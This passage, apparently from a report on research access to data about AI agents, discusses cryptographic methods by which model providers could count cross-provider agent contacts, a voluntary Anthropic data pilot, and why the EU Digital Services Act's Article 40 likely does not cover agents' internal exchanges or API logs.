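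Three model providers could do something similar with fingerprints of text. Cryptographic methods let two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. The providers could use such a method to find contacts that cross from one provider to another, compute the two sums under encryption, and publish them with added noise. AI providers do not seem to have done this. They would first have to agree on what counts as an agent and a contact, and on how to fingerprint text.

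### Legal access

The pilot was voluntary, and Anthropic chose groups it already knew. Anthropic found the work slow and expensive, and is now asking other researchers what they would want to study.

The best-known legal right of access is in Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act. It lets approved researchers study risks to society by requesting data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A public site for agents could be covered if it grew that large, but the tickets and emails that agents exchange inside companies would not be. A model provider's API logs are probably not covered either, unless regulators decide that they belong to a search engine or platform of that size. Other laws may give access in particular cases, such as to a regulator investigating an incident, but this access can't replace a sample of ordinary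 contacts.
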